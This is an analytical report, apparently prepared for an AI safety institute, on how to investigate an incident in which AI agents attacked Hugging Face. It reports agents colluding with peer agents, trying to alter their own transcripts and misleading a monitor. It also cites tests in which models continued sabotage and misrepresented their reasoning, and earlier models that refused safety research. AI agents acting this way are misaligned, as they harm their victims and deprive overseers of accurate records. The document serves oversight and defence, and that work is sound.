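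Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis agents built a timeline, listed the login details the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. OpenAI confirms that the reconstruction was already under way when its team made contact.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, more detailed technical account. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The agents had split up and encrypted much of the code they sent, and Hugging Face used open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, to decipher most of it.

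Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has an interest in showing that they work, and it has not published error rates for the analysis. But some of the work is easy to check, such as whether deciphered code makes sense as a set of commands. The two investigations also agree to some extent, since Wijk and colleagues found in OpenAI's transcripts that the agents lost access on 13 July, as Hugging Face had reported.

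The victim, Hugging Face, had records of what the agents did on its systems, but not of their reasoning or most of their planning. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the attack. An institute with only these records and an open-weight model could have told a minister what the attacker had reached at Hugging Face, but not why.

The episode also shows why an institute may be unable to pick a neutral supplier at the start. If Hugging Face had sent its log to OpenAI's models, it would have given details of the intrusion, including stolen credentials, to the company whose agents had carried it out. Hugging Face avoided this risk by running the analysis on its own computers, and did not have to guess who was responsible.

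Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise recommends planning forensic tools with the expectation that an AI model may refuse requests.

### Comparing the fallbacks

An institute has three main ways to depend less on the developer under investigation.

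| Fallback | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's model | Probably similar to using the developer's own | The rival has its own interest in the result and may not be allowed to see the evidence |
| An open-weight model on state computers | Reserved hardware and staff to maintain it | It is usually less capable than the best closed models |
| A contract agreed beforehand | Mostly negotiation, plus any reserved capacity | It may not survive a safety pause or a government order |

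A rival may benefit if an investigation makes its competitor look careless, or it may prefer a mild verdict because its own agents have done something similar. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, the day after the investigators arrived at OpenAI. Even if Claude had analysed the Hugging Face attack perfectly, OpenAI and Anthropic's critics could have questioned its neutrality.

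Sharing the evidence with a rival is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI limited the published report to 30 passages of raw reasoning to protect its intellectual property, so it is very unlikely that it would have let anyone send 1,300 complete transcripts to Anthropic's servers. A rival's model is therefore more useful for analysing victims' records, but only if the rival lifts its filters. Hugging Face ran into such filters with Claude.

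An open-weight model avoids several of these difficulties. Once the institute has downloaded it, nobody else can change the version, read the queries or switch it off. The institute could run it at the developer's premises, so that sensitive transcripts need not leave the building. The model may still refuse some requests, because refusals can come from its training as well as from an outside filter. Staff should therefore test it on real attack logs in advance.

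The main disadvantage of open-weight models is that they are less capable. The research group Epoch AI estimates that they are about four months behind the best models in general, and AISI puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about 30 to 50 percent as long as the best models can. The loss in an investigation could be smaller, because reading a record of an attack may be easier than carrying one out. But the gap could be larger if the agents under investigation ran on an unreleased model like HPIM.

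GLM-5.2 was about a month old when Hugging Face used it, and was reportedly close to the leading models. Fortune (2026), citing Business Insider, describes it as on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An institute that vets one open-weight model and keeps using it for a year would have a much weaker tool, so it needs to vet newer models regularly.

Running such a model takes powerful hardware but not an extraordinary budget. GLM-5.2 has roughly 750 billion parameters, according to Goniomma, and would need something like a server with eight high-end graphics processors. Suppose one server can read 20,000 tokens a second and costs $25 an hour to rent. It would take about 90 hours to scan the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts once, at an average of 5 million tokens each. Twenty servers could do one scan in four and a half hours and all twelve in just over two days.

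Renting computing for the twelve scans would cost about $27,000, much less than the roughly $400,000 in credits that the actual investigation used. However, this estimate excludes the follow-up work by analysis agents and relies on a rough guess about speed. AISI could use public computing instead of renting. It would be harder to have the model installed, the scanners validated and the servers available on the day of an incident.

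An open-weight model may also come from the company under investigation. If the institute were investigating Z.ai's agents, GLM-5.2 would raise the same doubts that GPT-5.6 Sol raised in July, although Z.ai could not read the queries or cut off the service. A government may also have security concerns about a Chinese model. Keeping the model off the internet would prevent it from sending data out, but not from writing a misleading summary. The institute should therefore have at least two open-weight models ready, from different developers.

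A contract is the best way to get what only the developer can provide. For the tools, it could guarantee named staff a model without cyber filters, a minimum processing speed and a fixed version for the length of an investigation, and bar the developer from seeing their queries. For the evidence, it could require the developer to preserve logs, keep the models involved available for tests and let the institute choose the questions and dates. It could also limit redactions to agreed categories and provide for a public statement if the institute disagrees.

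Developers would probably accept the clauses on tools more readily than those on evidence. Lifting a filter for a few vetted people is a small concession, while letting a government decide which transcripts to read could reveal trade secrets and expose the developer to legal liability. An institute that secures only access to the tools would still avoid some of the delays that METR and Hugging Face both faced. It has more bargaining power before an incident, when developers want its tests and good opinion, than afterwards, when their lawyers are involved.

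These options work best together. On the first day, when nobody may know whose agents are responsible, the institute can use an open-weight model to scan the victims' logs. Once it has identified the developer, the institute can use that company's model to scan the large volume of transcripts, then repeat the most important scans with the open-weight model. Staff should read the cases where the two models' results differ and a sample of those where they match, because different models can make the same mistakes.

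## Can the tools fail in the incident they are used to analyse?

An institute can get a misleading account of an incident even if it owns its computers, fixes the version of its model and keeps its queries private. The model that reads the evidence may be the one that misbehaved, or be similar enough to overlook the same things. The evidence may also mislead whatever reads it. These failures are harder to catch than an analysis agent's ordinary errors, because checking the analysis with a similar model may only confirm them.

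### An analyst that took part in the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis in the Hugging Face investigation and had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their methods were not robust to deliberate deception by the analysis agents. They noticed no lies, but they are not confident that they would have detected one.

There were two reasons for concern. During the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity that its reasoning identified as out of scope. Reading many transcripts of agents working together might also make an analysis agent more likely to side with those agents.

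An analysis agent could mislead investigators just by leaving a serious case out of its report. The omission would look like any other missed case, so the fact that nobody noticed a lie is only weak reassurance.

The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that did the analysis had no memory of the attack and no obvious stake in how the report described it. That makes deception less likely but doesn't rule it out. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because of a general inclination to help their "peers", which requires neither memory of the attack nor self-interest.

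### Would a model sabotage safety work?

The closest direct evidence comes from tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company and has to complete a whole task without human help. The scenarios differ in the research's purpose, its method and whether it would threaten the tested model's continued operation. AISI tested four Claude models, using autograders and human reviewers to look for sabotage.

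None of the four sabotaged the research unprompted. The autograders did flag some cases, but people reviewed these and attributed them to grading errors.

AISI also tested what happens when sabotage is already under way. A separate model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it. AISI cut this text off at various points and gave it to the tested model as the history of its task. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none.

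When Mythos Preview continued an attempt that already contained reasoning about sabotage, its output to the user also misrepresented its reasoning 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know what causes the difference. An institute should therefore save its analysis agents' reasoning along with their reports, so that staff can compare the two.

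The continuation test somewhat resembles incident analysis, since both give a model a long record of misconduct. But an analysis agent reads that record as evidence about another agent, while the test presents it as the model's own unfinished work. AISI also says it is unclear whether models that continue sabotage are more likely to start it.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the reassuring results. When prompted, all four models could reliably distinguish AISI's scenarios from real use, so they may have behaved better in the tests than they would outside them. AISI tested a limited range of scenarios, none of them about incident analysis, and the April round did not include GPT-5.6 Sol.

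Finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios also doesn't rule out a low rate of it. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent. The Hugging Face investigators ran twelve scans of about 1,300 transcripts, or about 15,600 readings. An analysis agent would sabotage about 156 of those readings at a rate of 1 percent, and about 16 at 0.1 percent.

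AISI's earlier tests found a more visible problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reported no confirmed sabotage by four leading models, but two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in safety research. By April 2026 these refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models AISI tested. A refusal would slow an investigation, but the institute would at least know that it needed another tool.

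### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An honest model with no connection to the incident may still overlook what other models overlook. Two models have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did accurate models from different developers.

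Taking a majority vote among several models is less useful when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

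Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases. The number of independent votes is:

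effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × correlation)

For nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or the equivalent of about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges who all agreed would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

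*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) has the most relevant figures for an institute because it covers GPT-5.6 Sol itself, along with Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three models had to pick the better of two responses. On a general dataset they were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a safety dataset, where they were less accurate, the correlation was 0.60.

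Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the test data. If 4 percent of the labels in the general dataset were wrong, accurate judges would appear to fail together on those items, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that label errors would change the result little for ten weaker judges, but such errors matter more for accurate judges, which make few real mistakes. The true correlation between leading models could therefore be lower than 0.6.

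### How much does a second reader help?

Suppose that two models read the same transcripts and each misses 10 percent of the real cases. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If they are correlated, the share that both miss is:

both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two readers each miss 10 percent of items and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, both would miss 6.4 percent of items (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064). The second reader would catch only about a third of what the first one missed.

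Choosing a model from another family may help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of models that label products for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

| Correlation between the readers | Cases that both miss | First reader's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.34 (different families in *SynthAVE*) | 4.1% | 59% |
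| 0.53 (same family in *SynthAVE*) | 5.8% | 42% |
| 0.60 (leading models on the safety dataset) | 6.4% | 36% |

But Hossain and colleagues found almost no such advantage on their general dataset. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between three Google Gemini models. The correlation seems to depend on the task, so an institute would have to measure it on its own labelled transcripts.

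Correlated misses can also make a search look more complete than it is. If two readers each find 90 of 100 real cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, about 86 of the cases they find are the same. A common estimate of the total multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 90 × 90 / 86.4, or about 94. The readers have found about 94 different cases between them, so it looks as if none are missing, when about six are. The estimate is correct only if the readers' misses are independent.

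A weaker model can be the better second reader. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, though the small models were wrong about 34 percent of the time. With a second reader like that, 4.4 percent of cases would get past both readers, compared with 6.4 percent for two strong readers whose errors had a correlation of 0.6.

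Such a weak reader would probably raise too many false alarms to be practical. If it also wrongly flagged 34 percent of harmless transcripts, it would produce about 13,600 false alarms in an archive of 40,000. A newer open-weight model should raise far fewer, but it may also share more of the leading models' mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models' errors become more similar as their accuracy rises.

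### Leniency towards similar models

A model may also mark some agents more leniently than others. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

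*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this favouritism among four families of open-weight models. A judge from a strong family might prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family, such as whether the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers more than the other three judges did. All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The make-up of the panel changed 18.5 percent of outcomes, compared with a panel that gave each family equal weight.

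Much of the favouritism may arise because a judge model can more easily predict text from its own family. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the measured favouritism fell by 61 percent.

This could help to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's charitable summaries of the Hugging Face attack, since most of the agents ran on another OpenAI model. But Goel and Awuni studied bias in judging the quality of answers, and it is uncertain whether that bias also affects how seriously a model takes misconduct. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's models, so their work cannot show whether a rival's model would have been stricter.

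### Matching safeguards to failures

The remaining failures come from the evidence. An agent's written reasoning can mislead its reader, as it misled one of Anthropic's monitors in tests on the Mythos 5 incident. Records may also be incomplete, or agents may have altered them before investigators receive them. In either case, a second model reading the same text could make the same mistake, so an institute needs several kinds of safeguard.

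| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves uncovered | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | Deception or leniency by the model under investigation | Mistakes that both models make | Tests on labelled questions, with mixed results |
| Planted known cases | Misses that nobody would otherwise notice | Behaviour that nobody thought to plant | A similar check on times in the Hugging Face investigation |
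| Blind duplicate analysis | One analyst's slips, and deference to an earlier account | Blind spots that both analysts have | Tests of model panels, but none in the Hugging Face investigation |
| Hand-read random samples | Frequent errors or bias in the models' analysis | Rare cases | Human review has corrected models' errors, mostly in cases they had flagged |
| Simple non-AI searches | Deception, leniency and misleading reasoning | Behaviour without a fixed pattern | Use in real incidents |
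| Records that agents cannot reach | Later changes to the evidence | Events that nobody recorded, and errors in reading | Partial evidence from the Hugging Face investigation |

When the main tool is under suspicion, the obvious protection is a model from another family, which has no part in the incident. The evidence that it improves accuracy is less clear. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel provided as much information as 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was correct 71.3 percent of the time, the highest accuracy of any panel they tried. On the general dataset, it was correct 91.5 percent of the time, slightly below the 93.3 percent achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. In a search, the vote matters less, because staff can read any transcript that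 either model flags.

An institute can measure how much an analysis misses by planting cases for it to find, but not by checking whether models agree. If an analysis agent finds all of 29 planted cases, the institute can be 95 percent confident that the agent finds at least 90 percent of similar cases. The Hugging Face investigators ran a similar test with hidden clock times, but it checked only the timeline. Planted cases are less useful against deception. The models in AISI's sabotage tests could tell a test from real use, so a deceptive agent might report the planted cases and leave out real ones.

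A duplicate analysis works best if the second analyst starts from the records without seeing the first one's conclusions. In the Hugging Face investigation, the second opinion on the malicious code change came from an analyst who had seen the first account, which may have influenced it. Two copies of the same model are likely to have the same bias even if neither sees the other's conclusions.

People may make better duplicates than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If two human readers each missed 10 percent of cases and their misses had a correlation of 0.2, they would both miss the same 2.8 percent of cases. Forecasting is a different task, so these correlations are only a rough guide. An institute would not have enough staff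 to duplicate a whole investigation by hand, but it could duplicate the few findings that a minister will rely on most.

Staff can detect a frequent bias in an analysis agent's summaries, whatever its cause, by reading a sample of the transcripts themselves and comparing them with the summaries. They would probably miss a bias that affected only a handful of serious cases. A simple program should draw the sample, because an agent that chose the transcripts could steer staff away from the important ones.

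Simple searches have the best record. A program that looks for outside addresses or unusually large transfers ignores a model's explanations and cannot favour a related model. AISI discovered its own incident in July 2026 because its security team detected unusual data transfers. But these searches cannot judge motive or recognise deception in ordinary language, and they usually return many harmless cases.

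Protected records are the only safeguard here that preserves the evidence, though a model can still misread intact records. An institute can store its own logs on a system the tested agents cannot access, and compare a developer's records with the victims'. Many agents in the Hugging Face attack aimed to change their past transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent succeeded, but could not rule it out.

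None of this shows how well the safeguards would work together against an analysis agent that was trying to deceive investigators. An institute could test this in an exercise by secretly instructing one analysis agent to hide some of the known cases in the records of an old incident, then checking whether staff noticed. AISI has experience with similar tests. It has studied how well monitors detect sabotage by coding agents and has stress-tested the internal monitors of leading AI companies.
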